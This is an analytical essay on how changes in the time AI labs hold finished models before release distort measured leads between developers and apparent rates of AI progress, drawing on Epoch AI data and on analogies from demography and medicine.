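# How changing holding periods distort measured trends in AI leads

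## Release dates, completion dates and the measured lag between AI developers

Analysts usually compare AI developers by release date. To measure how far one laboratory trails another, or how far open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) trail closed ones (which run only through the services of their developer or its partners), they count the months between the releases of two models that are about equally good. Release dates are public and exact to the day, but a laboratory has a model before the public does. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the risk report published with it, dates the end of training to August 2022. Dating OpenAI's capability by the release therefore places it about seven months late.

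An error of that size distorts a comparison between developers only if their waits before release differ, because it cancels out when the waits are about equal.

### Two developers on one timeline

Take one level of capability, say a given score on a hard exam, and two developers, a leader and a follower. The *completion date* is the date on which a developer first has that level in a working internal model. The *release date* is the date on which a model of that level becomes available to the general public. The time between the two is the *holding period*. With invented dates:

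| | Completion date | Release date | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
| Follower | 1 October | 1 November | 1 month |
| Difference | 9 months (true lead) | 4 months (measured lag) | 5 months (holding difference) |

An outsider sees only the release column and gets a *measured lag* of four months. The *true lead*, the time between the two completion dates, is nine. The missing five months are the *holding difference*, which is the leader's holding period minus the follower's. This works for any dates, since a completion date is just a release date minus a holding period:

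true lead = (follower's release − follower's holding period) − (leader's release − leader's holding period) = measured lag + holding difference

If the follower is the one that sits on its models longer, the holding difference is negative and the measured lag overstates the lead.

Release and completion dates here refer to a level of capability, not a particular model, because a laboratory can reach a level with a model it never releases and then release a different model at that level months later. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, notes that some internal models are later released to the public while others never are. The completion date is when the first model reached the level, whether or not that model was released.

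### What counts as completion

A language model's completion date could be the end of pretraining, the end of post-training or the first internal use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings of the model's answers. Staff start using the model at some point during this process. For GPT-4, the choice of completion date makes a very large difference.

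The August 2022 date almost certainly refers to pretraining. According to the system card, OpenAI was "iteratively improving the model" from then on, and *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the end of pretraining about seven months before release. The public version came much later. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on what it called "GPT-4-launch" on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. GPT-4's holding period is therefore about seven months if measured from the end of pretraining, and possibly just a few days if measured from the end of post-training. First internal use falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned that staff had been using GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but gave no starting date.

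Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal use. Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed when only its developer has access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and counts any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not the public has access to it. It reserves the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use. Under this second definition, a model's first internal deployment could come after its release, which would make the holding period negative.

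Completion here means the first working internal model with the capability in question, as in the timeline above. For GPT-4 and exam-type tests, the completion date is August 2022 or very soon after. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so most of what those exams measured was there when pretraining ended. A working model may have come slightly later, because the base model needed careful prompting to answer questions. The outside experts whom OpenAI hired to look for dangerous behaviour found it hard to use, and had access instead to early versions such as "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI began recruiting those experts in August 2022, so a usable version probably came soon after pretraining ended.

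Other capabilities appear only after pretraining. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, OpenAI found the GPT-4 base model only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with post-training. The "reasoning" models that followed from 2024 likewise owe much of their skill in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Dating these capabilities to the end of pretraining would credit developers with them too early. The right proxy for when a developer first had a capability is the end of the stage that produced it. A dated report of internal use is still useful because it shows that the developer had the model by that date.

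### What counts as release

The release date is more certain than the completion date, but still open to some dispute. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) quotes Microsoft's confirmation that it had customised the model for search. On 14 March, ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4, while outside developers had to join a waiting list. A subscription that anyone can buy counts as general availability, whereas the Bing preview was a limited release. Using the start of the preview as the release date would shorten the holding period by five weeks.

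Announcement dates can also mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a version release date of 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. The weights of an open-weight model may also come out after hosted access begins. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, but released the weights eleven days later, and it recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of open-weight release, therefore proposes recording four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability and the point at which a given kind of user can actually deploy it. For comparing what developers can build, hosted availability to the general public fits the definition of release, so Kimi K3's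 release date is 16 July. Someone worried about what third parties can do with the weights would use the date the weights came out.

### Months, points and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The gap between two developers can be measured in time or in points. On a chart of capability against date, the measured lag is the horizontal distance between the two developers' curves. The *score gap* is the vertical distance, which is the difference in score between their best released models on a given date. Converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the leader's scores are rising. A six-point gap equals a lag of six months if the leader gains 12 points a year and three months if it gains 24, so the lag can halve while the score gap stays the same.

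The scale that analysts use most in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which boils a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) down to one number. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and few models have taken all the same ones. Schools have the same difficulty when students sit different exams, and the ECI borrows their remedy, a technique called item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the underlying approach, which estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, on one scale. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

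expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, moving from an ECI of 140 to 150 should lift a model from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks with a shallower slope, the same ten points are worth a rise from 39% to 59%.

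Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the zero point is arbitrary. A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to be included. Scores for older models can change because Epoch refits the whole index when new data come in and has also revised how it calculates the index. Its October 2025 table lists o3 at about 144 and its 2026 table lists it at about 147, so the gap between o3 and GPT-5 shrank from nearly six points to under three although neither model had changed.

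The ECI fit does not use release dates, so holding periods cause no error in a released model's score. The distortion arises only when someone plots the scores by release date.

### Looking backward and looking forward

*How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader released a model as good as the follower's current best model. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best model.

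OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the open-weight R1, which matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. This gap counts as the lag for January 2025 when looking backward and for September 2024 when looking forward. Only the backward-looking lag can be measured for today, because nobody knows when open models will match the closed models that are still ahead. A forward-looking chart has to leave out these unfinished gaps, which may well be the long ones, so its most recent lags could look too short.

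A lag measured backward from the follower's release depends on the follower's recent holding period and the leader's earlier one. For example, the lag dated January 2025 depends on how long DeepSeek held R1 that winter and how long OpenAI held o1-preview before releasing it the previous September.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models trail works through the calendar one day at a time:

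1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day.
2. Look back along the *public frontier* (the highest capability among released models on each date) for the most recent day on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days that have passed since. That is the lag for the day in question.
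4. Average the lags over the whole window.

Because every ECI score is an estimate, Epoch tests whether the old frontier model is significantly better than the open one. It draws random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, then recalculates the index and compares the two models on each sample. The open model counts as having caught up if it beats the old frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous standard for the follower. Epoch reports that if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six. The score gap, a simpler measure, is the average difference in points between the frontier and the best open model across the same days.

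An earlier version from Epoch AI, published in October 2025, measured the horizontal distance between the open and closed curves at each ECI level and averaged over levels, whereas the 2026 version averages over days. The October 2025 version also counted statistical ties as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125, matched GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. Any change between the two published averages is therefore partly due to the change in procedure. In the GPT-4 case, adding the seven months that OpenAI held the model before release to the 14 months gives a true lead of about 21 months, minus however long DeepSeek held its own model.

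Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the real gap, partly because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons.

### The threshold-crossing method

The LessWrong study uses 17 separate benchmarks, nine public and eight private, instead of a combined index. For most of them, it sets score thresholds five percentage points apart and measures the time from when the first closed model passes each threshold to when the first open model does. Each of these lags is one data point, dated to the open model's release. The trend is a smoothed curve through about 110 such points.

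One release can end several measured lags at once, some of which may have begun long before. A commenter asked how Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, could be ten months behind on one step when it was plainly closer to the frontier than that. *How far behind are open models?* answered that the step had gone about ten months without any open model crossing it, and that the method records how long a gap had been open when a model closes it.

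The difficulty is that some models were never tested on a given benchmark. If one of them would have been the first to pass a step, the measured lag starts or ends too late. The study discards a data point where an untested model would probably have changed the result much. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made the initial judgements, and the human researchers overruled some of them, always to include a data point. The first model to pass a step is also likely to have had a lucky run, an effect known as the "winner's curse". Benchmarks that test more closed models than open ones give closed models more chances of a lucky run, which makes the lag start too early and appear longer.

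The two procedures can disagree even on perfect data. Suppose closed developers release a model that scores 150 on 1 January and another that scores 155 on 1 April, and an open model reaches 150 on 1 June. The threshold method dates the 150 mark to 1 January and gives a lag of five months. Epoch's rule, read literally, counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the open model, 31 March, and gives a lag of two months. Epoch's wording could also mean the release date of the matched model, which would give five months as well. If no better open model appears in June, Epoch's daily lag grows by another month, while the threshold method records no change until an open model crosses another threshold.

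## How a change in holding periods shifts the measured lag

To say that the gap between two developers is growing or shrinking, an analyst has to compare it at two points in time. Holding periods may have changed in between. Since the true lead is the measured lag plus the holding difference,

measured lag = true lead − holding difference

Write this equation once for an early capability level and once for a later one, subtract the early version from the later one, and the result is

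change in measured lag = change in true lead − change in holding difference

The holding difference is subtracted, so the measured lag falls when that difference grows and rises when it shrinks.

### When the holding difference stays the same

If the holding difference is the same at both points, the last term is zero, so the measured lag shows the right trend even though its level is wrong. Suppose the leader always holds its models for six months and the follower for one. If the true lead falls from 14 months to 10, the measured lag falls from 9 to 5. Both measured figures are five months too low, but the fall of four months is correct.

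Epidemiologists rely on the same fact when they measure an epidemic's growth from case reports, which arrive some time after people are infected. *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (2007) shows that if infections grow exponentially and the pattern of reporting delays stays fixed, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections.

Percentage changes in the lag are less robust than changes in months, which matters for claims that a lag has halved. In the example above, the true lead fell by 29% and the measured lag by 44%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and they describe the closing time as halving with each generation. If closed developers had held their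 models three months longer than open ones throughout, the true leads would have been 11.5 and 7.8 months. The fall would still be 3.7 months, but that is about a third rather than nearly half.

Many complaints about release dates concern only the size of the lead, not its trend. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the ECI, and added that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add another month, which would make the lead about 5.4 to 6.3 months. But the extra month affects the trend only if American laboratories used to test for less time or Chinese laboratories used to test for longer.

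### The four ways a holding period can change

In the table below, one holding period changes at a time. The true lead is 12 months throughout. Both developers start with a four-month holding period, so the measured lag also starts at 12 months.

| What changes | Measured lag before | Measured lag after | False trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's holding period shrinks from 4 months to 1 | 12 months | 15 months | The gap seems to widen |
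| Leader's holding period grows from 4 months to 7 | 12 months | 9 months | The gap seems to narrow |
| Follower's holding period shrinks from 4 months to 1 | 12 months | 9 months | The gap seems to narrow |
| Follower's holding period grows from 4 months to 7 | 12 months | 15 months | The gap seems to widen |

When both holding periods change, the effects combine. If both developers shorten their holding periods by three months, the measured lag stays the same. The measured lag falsely narrows the most when the leader lengthens its holding period and the follower shortens its own. If the leader held its models for seven months and the follower for one, the measured lag would be six months, half of the true lead.

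A leader can appear to pull ahead just by releasing sooner. Medicine has a similar problem, called lead-time bias, because doctors count survival from the date of diagnosis. A patient who will die of cancer in 2030 survives for three years if a doctor finds the cancer in 2027 and for five years if screening finds it in 2025, even if the earlier treatment does no good. Oke, Brown and colleagues (2023) write in *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* that screening will always "start the clock earlier". They criticise a British target of having 55,000 more people a year survive for five years after diagnosis, because the health service could meet it without anyone living longer. In AI, the leader's release corresponds to the diagnosis and the follower's matching release to the death. If the leader releases earlier, the measured lag grows even though the follower's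 matching release comes on the same day as before.

### A leader that releases sooner

Suppose the true lead stays at 12 months and the follower releases its models as soon as it finishes them. The leader's holding period falls from seven months to two. With invented dates:

| | Leader completes | Leader releases | Follower completes and releases | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier level | 1 January 2022 | 1 August 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 5 months |
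| Later level | 1 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 10 months |

The measured lag doubles although neither developer has gained on the other.

The score gap moves in the same direction. Suppose both developers improve by one point a month. While the leader holds its models for seven months, the public sees the level that the leader reached seven months ago and the follower's current level, which the leader reached 12 months ago. The score gap is therefore five points. With a holding period of two months it is ten. (The change also makes the public frontier rise faster for a while, which is a separate distortion.)

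But the score gap responds sooner than the backward-looking lag. Suppose the leader switches to the shorter holding period with the model it completes on 1 January 2024. When that model comes out on 1 March, the score gap jumps from five points to ten. The backward-looking lag stays at five months because the follower is still matching models the leader released under the old practice. The lag starts to rise only in August, when the follower passes the last of those models, and reaches ten months in January 2025.

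A backward-looking lag depends on the leader's earlier holding period, so what the leader is holding back today does not affect it yet. scaling01 noticed this with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had only a limited release in April 2026. Including it did not change the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 scored well below it. The score gap, however, does depend on whether an analyst includes such a model.

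### Why shorter holding periods can't explain a collapse

Someone who knows that OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it might reason as follows:

1. AI companies used to hold finished models for many months, and now they release them sooner.
2. Release dates therefore date old models too late by many months, and new models by only a few.
3. The lag measured from release dates has collapsed.
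4. So at least part of the collapse is an artefact of changing release practice.

If leading companies' holding periods shrank, release dates misplace older models by more than newer ones. Dating the leader too late makes it look closer to the follower than it was, so the early measured gaps were much too small and the later ones only slightly too small. If the measured lag also collapsed, correcting both errors would make the collapse steeper, so shorter holding periods would not explain it.

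For example, suppose the measured lag falls from 12 months to 4 while the leader's holding period falls from 7 months to 2, and the follower releases immediately. The true lead falls from 19 months to 6, a drop of 13 months, while the measured lag drops by only 8.

A holding period is a hidden part of the lead that was never in the measured lag, so removing it can't make the measured lag smaller. The mistake is probably tempting because shortening any part of the lead seems like it should shrink the gap.

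Shorter holding periods would create a false narrowing in the measured lag only if the followers' holding periods shrank by more than the leader's.

Another version of the argument, which also gets the direction of the distortion right, is that leaders now hold their models for longer. Cloutier and colleagues discuss the objection that recent closing times are "artificially deflated" because Anthropic and OpenAI spend more time on safety testing than the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu. They reply that this is not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was released in June, 114 days after mid-February 2026, when they assume Mythos's training ended.

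If those two figures represented leaders' holding periods in general, and followers' holding periods had stayed the same, their reply would be stronger than they make it. The leader's holding period would have fallen by 104 days, so measuring by release dates would miss more than three months of real narrowing. But the 218 days almost certainly run from the end of pretraining, and the mid-February date is an assumption. More importantly, the closing times start from the releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so it is those models' holding periods that could distort the trend. The figures for GPT-4 and Fable 5 are at best a rough guide to them.

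### Mixing completion dates with release dates

Even if the leader's holding period hasn't grown and the follower's hasn't shrunk, holding periods can produce a false collapse if someone measures the early gaps from the leader's completion date and the later ones from its release date.

Suppose the true lead is 12 months, the follower releases its models as soon as it completes them, and the leader always holds its models for seven months before release. The measured gap is 12 months when counted from the leader's completion date, but five months when counted from its release date. An analyst who uses the completion date for the early gap and the release date for the later one will report that the lead shrank by seven months, even though it stayed at 12.

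In general, the false fall equals the leader's holding period at the later date, since this is the stretch of time that the later count leaves out. Here are all four combinations for the earlier example, in which the leader's holding period falls from seven months to two:

| How the analyst dates the leader | Early gap | Later gap | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion both times | 12 months | 12 months | None, which is correct |
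| Release both times | 5 months | 10 months | Widens by 5 months |
| Completion early, release later | 12 months | 10 months | Narrows by 2 months |
| Release early, completion later | 5 months | 12 months | Widens by 7 months |

If the leader now releases quickly, mixed dates can cause only a small false collapse in the measured lag. The error is largest when the leader's later holding period is long.

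Even careful work can mix dates like this, because the easiest date to find varies from model to model. In 2022, laboratories often described models in papers without releasing them. Epoch AI's data on the gap between the US and China lists Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla as unreleased and gives their announcement dates, April and March 2022 respectively. An announcement can come long before any release, though it isn't a completion date either. Someone who counts from the PaLM paper to the first open model that matched PaLM, and then from GPT-5's release to the first open model that matched GPT-5, has mixed two kinds of date. Epoch's own trend avoids the problem for PaLM and Chinchilla, because neither has an ECI score in that data.

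Remarks by company executives are another source of completion dates. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, argued that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was comparing training dates: Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained its V3 model in November and December 2024. By release date, the same two models are only about six months apart, since Sonnet came out in June and V3 on 26 December. The holding difference for this pair was therefore between one and four months. (Neither figure is a lag at equal capability, because Amodei considered Sonnet still clearly better.)

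Amodei's comparison is consistent because he used training dates for both models. Charting his lag of 7 to 10 months next to a 2026 lag measured from release to release would be misleading. If the difference in holding periods had stayed the same, the chart would show a false narrowing of one to four months.

scaling01 faced this choice with Mythos Preview and decided against mixing. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of the model from 24 February 2026, but scaling01 used the official launch date of 7 April, on the grounds that nobody knows when other models became available internally. The choice makes a noticeable difference. scaling01's trend line has Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's score around 7 March 2027, which is 11 months after the April launch. Counted from February, the same forecast gives a lag of more than 12 months. Counted from June, when the public got Fable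 5, which has nearly the same score, it gives about nine.

### How large the effect can be

A holding period can't fall below zero, so shortening it can shift the measured lag by no more than its starting length. A leader that used to hold its models for seven months can cause at most seven months of false widening. A follower that used to hold its models for one month can cause at most one month of false narrowing, so followers releasing sooner would explain little of a much larger collapse in the measured lag.

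The effect also has to end once holding periods settle at their new length, because the measured lag then moves in step with the true lead again. A false trend from shrinking holding periods therefore can't continue for many years, which is a problem for anyone who extrapolates a release-based trend. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on the date in the title.

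Dborin didn't take the forecast very seriously. When he measured the lag on 18 benchmarks separately and averaged the results, the average stayed almost flat over time, at just under five months. But suppose the forecast came true and the measured lag fell to zero, so that both sides released equally good models on the same day. The true lead would then equal the difference in holding periods. If closed developers were holding their models four months longer than open ones, they would still be four months ahead.

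The limit on how much holding periods can grow is looser. A leader's holding period can't grow by more than the time between two releases. If a leader releases a model on 1 March and a better one on 1 June, its holding period can have grown by three months at most, because it can't have reached the higher level before the lower one. This limit is useful over a few months, but over two years it allows two years of growth and rules out very little. A cautious enough leader can even appear to be behind. If its true lead is four months and it holds a model for six, a follower that releases an equally capable model immediately will do so two months before the leader.

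### The break-even test

Outsiders don't know most holding periods, so it helps to turn the question around and ask how far the holding difference would have to change to account for the whole observed trend. Assume that the true lead stayed constant. The equation for changes then gives

required growth in the holding difference = earlier measured lag − later measured lag

If changes in holding periods explain the whole fall in the measured lag from 12 months to 4, the leader's holding period minus the follower's must have grown by eight months. If the follower started with a holding period of one month, releasing sooner could account for at most one of those eight months, so the leader's holding period must have grown by at least seven. Researchers can look for signs of that increase in system cards, interviews and reports of internal use.

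Changes in holding periods may well explain part of the trend. If the leader's holding period grew from two months to four and the follower's didn't change, two months of the eight-month fall in the measured lag are an artefact, and the true lead fell by six. If the leader's holding period shrank instead and the follower's stayed the same, holding periods explain none of the fall, and the true lead fell by more than eight months.

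A smaller trend takes a smaller change in holding periods to explain. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag of open-weight models on hacking tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The midpoint fell by two and a half months, and a leader holding its models that much longer before release would be enough to produce the drop.

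One way the test can go wrong is through the choice of endpoints. *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs each record-setting open model with an equally capable closed one and finds gaps ranging from 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Opus, to 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test using only these two pairs would require the holding difference to have grown by 7.6 months, but some of the contrast between them could come from when particular models happened to come out. Averages over several models, or a fitted trend, are safer.

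Errors in the estimated holding periods also add up. A change in the holding difference depends on four holding periods, an early one and a late one for each developer. If each estimate could be wrong by a month in either direction, the change could be wrong by as much as four months, which makes the test useless for a trend of two or three months. But if the measured lag fell by eight months and the best estimate were that the holding difference hadn't changed, at least four months of the fall would still need another explanation.

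### Followers that learn from released models

All of this assumes that the follower would finish its model on the same date regardless of what the leader released. That isn't quite true, because followers reverse-engineer released models and train on their outputs (distillation). Cloutier and colleagues see this as part of how open developers close each gap, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* likewise counts distillation among the ways others obtain a substitute for a model with restricted access.

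In the extreme case, the follower depends entirely on the leader's releases, needs ten months to match each one, and then releases its own model at once. Cutting the leader's holding period from seven months to two would shorten the true lead from 17 months to 12 but leave the measured lag at ten. If the follower depends only partly on the leader's releases, the measured lag rises by between zero and five months.

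## How changing holding periods distort the apparent speed of progress

Changing holding periods also distort how fast AI seems to be improving, even at a single laboratory. If a laboratory shortens the holding period with each model, its releases come closer together than the completions did, so the public sees the same progress in less time. In the table below, the laboratory's internal models improve by a steady 15 index points a year in both cases.

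| | Holding period shrinks from 7 months to 2 | Holding period grows from 2 months to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Completed in month 0, released in month 7 | Completed in month 0, released in month 2 |
| Last model | Completed in month 24, released in month 26 | Completed in month 12, released in month 17 |
| Actual progress | 30 points in 24 months | 15 points in 12 months |
| Progress the public sees | 30 points in 19 months | 15 points in 15 months |
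| Apparent rate | 18.9 points a year | 12 points a year |

The distortion lasts only while the holding period is changing. Once the holding period stops shrinking at two months, releases are again as far apart as completions, and the apparent rate falls back from 18.9 to 15. An outsider would see progress speed up and then slow down, although the actual rate stayed constant.

The total error is also limited, because cutting the holding period by five months lets the public see five months of progress early, or 6.25 points. But a line fitted to those 19 months and extended by two years would overshoot by about eight points, or six months of progress.

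### The general formula

Take any stretch of T months on the release calendar, and let the holding period change by Δ months over that stretch. The models that come out at the end have waited Δ months longer than those that came out at the start, so their completion dates span only T − Δ months. The public therefore sees T − Δ months of progress in T months:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − Δ/T)

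Here Δ/T is the change in the holding period per month of release time. It is −5/19 when the holding period shrinks in the table, which gives 15 × 24/19 = 18.9. When the holding period grows, it is 3/15, which gives 15 × 12/15 = 12. Dividing by completion time is an easy mistake, and using 5/24 instead of 5/19 would give 18.1.

The observed rate of progress falls to zero, its lower limit, if the holding period grows by a month every month, as it does when a laboratory keeps building models but stops releasing them. The observed rate has no upper limit, because a laboratory that released its whole backlog in one day would produce a vertical jump.

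### The tempo effect in demography

Demographers have known about the same problem since the 1940s. The total fertility rate adds up one year's birth rates at every age to estimate how many children a woman would have if those rates lasted. If women start having children later, some births move from this year to later ones, so the rate drops even if every woman ends up with as many children as before.

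Bongaarts and Feeney (1998), in *On the quantum and tempo of fertility*, proposed a correction for this "tempo" effect. It has the same form as the formula above, with the yearly rise in the average age at childbearing in place of Δ/T. If women have two children each but the average age at childbearing rises by a tenth of a year every year, the total fertility rate is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. When they applied the correction to the United States, they found that underlying fertility had stayed very close to two children per woman for 25 years, and that most of the worry about low fertility had been misplaced.

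*The quantum and tempo of life-cycle events* (Bongaarts and Feeney, 2006) later defined the distortion for births, marriages, deaths and other events whose average age can rise or fall. A model's release fits this definition if its holding period is treated as its age at release.

*Variance effects in the Bongaarts-Feeney formula* (Kohler and Philipov, 2001) showed that the correction gives biased results when the spread of ages at birth is changing as well as the average. The spread of holding periods matters for AI too, because the public frontier is the best model that any laboratory has released. Suppose two equally good laboratories each hold their models for four months, and later one holds for one month and the other for seven. The average is still four, but the quicker laboratory now sets the public frontier, so the relevant holding period has fallen from four months to one. The relevant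 holding period also falls when a laboratory that releases quickly takes the lead from one that releases slowly, even if neither changes its practice.

### Release spacing

A laboratory can keep capability from the public even if it releases every finished model immediately. If its internal models improve steadily between releases, a gain made the day after a release stays internal for almost the whole interval until the next one, and later gains stay internal for less time. The average delay is half the interval, so more frequent releases shorten the average holding period.

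Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and give an average interval between releases for each:

| Era | Average interval between releases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | 213 days | 107 days |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | 120 days | 60 days |
| Agentic, 2025 to August 2026 | 51 days | 26 days |

The waits, which are half the intervals, fell by 81 days, or 2.7 months, between the early scaling era and the agentic era. Over about two and a half years, this drop would make progress look about 9% faster than it was.

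The size of this effect is quite uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the 51-day interval to OpenAI and Anthropic, but don't specify whether each company released a model that often or the two combined did. If all three intervals are for the two companies combined, and they released about equally often, each company's own interval was about twice as long and the average wait fell by over five months. But half the interval overstates the average wait if capability arrives in jumps, because a laboratory that spends six months training one large model and releases it on completion hasn't held anything back.

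Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses the related problem that a higher cadence of releases "mechanically looks like faster progress". It prepares its data in four ways and reaches the same main conclusions with each. One of the four draws a straight line between successive record-setting releases instead of keeping the score flat until the next one. But this interpolation can't correct for the time that finished models spend waiting for release, because the line still runs from one release date to the next.

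### Did progress really speed up in April 2024?

The best-known claim of a recent acceleration comes from Epoch AI, which found that the highest ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Of 149 models dated from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch picked out the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

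Shorter holding periods could fully explain this speedup only if holding periods were at least 18 months long in April 2024. Suppose the true rate of progress stayed the same and holding periods were steady until then. In the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025, the public would have seen 20 × 1.9 = 38 months of progress. Holding periods would have had to fall by about 18 months to make up the difference, and they can't fall below zero.

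OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining ended. If holding periods had fallen from seven months to zero, the apparent rate of progress would have risen by 35%, from 8.3 points a year to 11.3. Closer release spacing adds 2.7 months, for a total fall of just under ten months. That is a little over half the fall required for the explanation to hold.

The 90% estimate is uncertain, however. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. At the low end, a six-month fall in holding periods would be enough to account for the difference between the slopes.

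A bigger problem is the assumption that holding periods were steady before the break. If they grew during those years, the early slope is too low, and a smaller fall afterwards could explain the contrast. Suppose they grew from zero to H months over the 28 months before April 2024 and then fell back to zero over the next 20. To produce the ratio of 1.85 between Epoch's fitted slopes, H has to satisfy

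(1 + H/20) / (1 − H/28) = 1.85

which gives H ≈ 7.3 months. That is far less than 18, and close to GPT-4's seven.

There is some reason to take this distortion seriously, because Epoch's early data mix two kinds of date. Epoch lists the first three record-setters, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, as unreleased, so their dates can't be release dates. GPT-4 and everything after it has a release date. Switching from announcement dates to release dates moves later models to the right on the chart, as a growing holding period does. But Epoch reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

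The data after December 2025 are stronger evidence against the idea. In the example with a rise and fall of 7.3 months, the true rate is about 11 points a year throughout, so the apparent rate should have dropped to 11 once holding periods reached zero in December 2025. Instead, later figures from Epoch AI show the frontier rising from 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Six months is a short period, and both scores have margins of error of two or three points. But Epoch also finds that the frontier advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, with no sign of the expected slowdown.

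Progress also sped up by different amounts on different benchmarks. A change in holding periods moves release dates but doesn't change scores, so it should speed up progress on every benchmark by roughly the same factor at the same time. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation, sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI later tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but none on WeirdML. The WeirdML result is weak evidence by itself because only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models.

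Epoch thinks a more likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, along with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Its data are best fitted by separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times faster for reasoning models. This would also explain why the speed-up was clearest in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Shorter holding periods may have exaggerated the acceleration, but they probably didn't cause most of it.

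### When the distortion reaches the gap

When a leader slows down, the score gap changes before the backward-looking lag does, as in the earlier example of a leader that releases sooner. The delay can be especially confusing with a slowdown.

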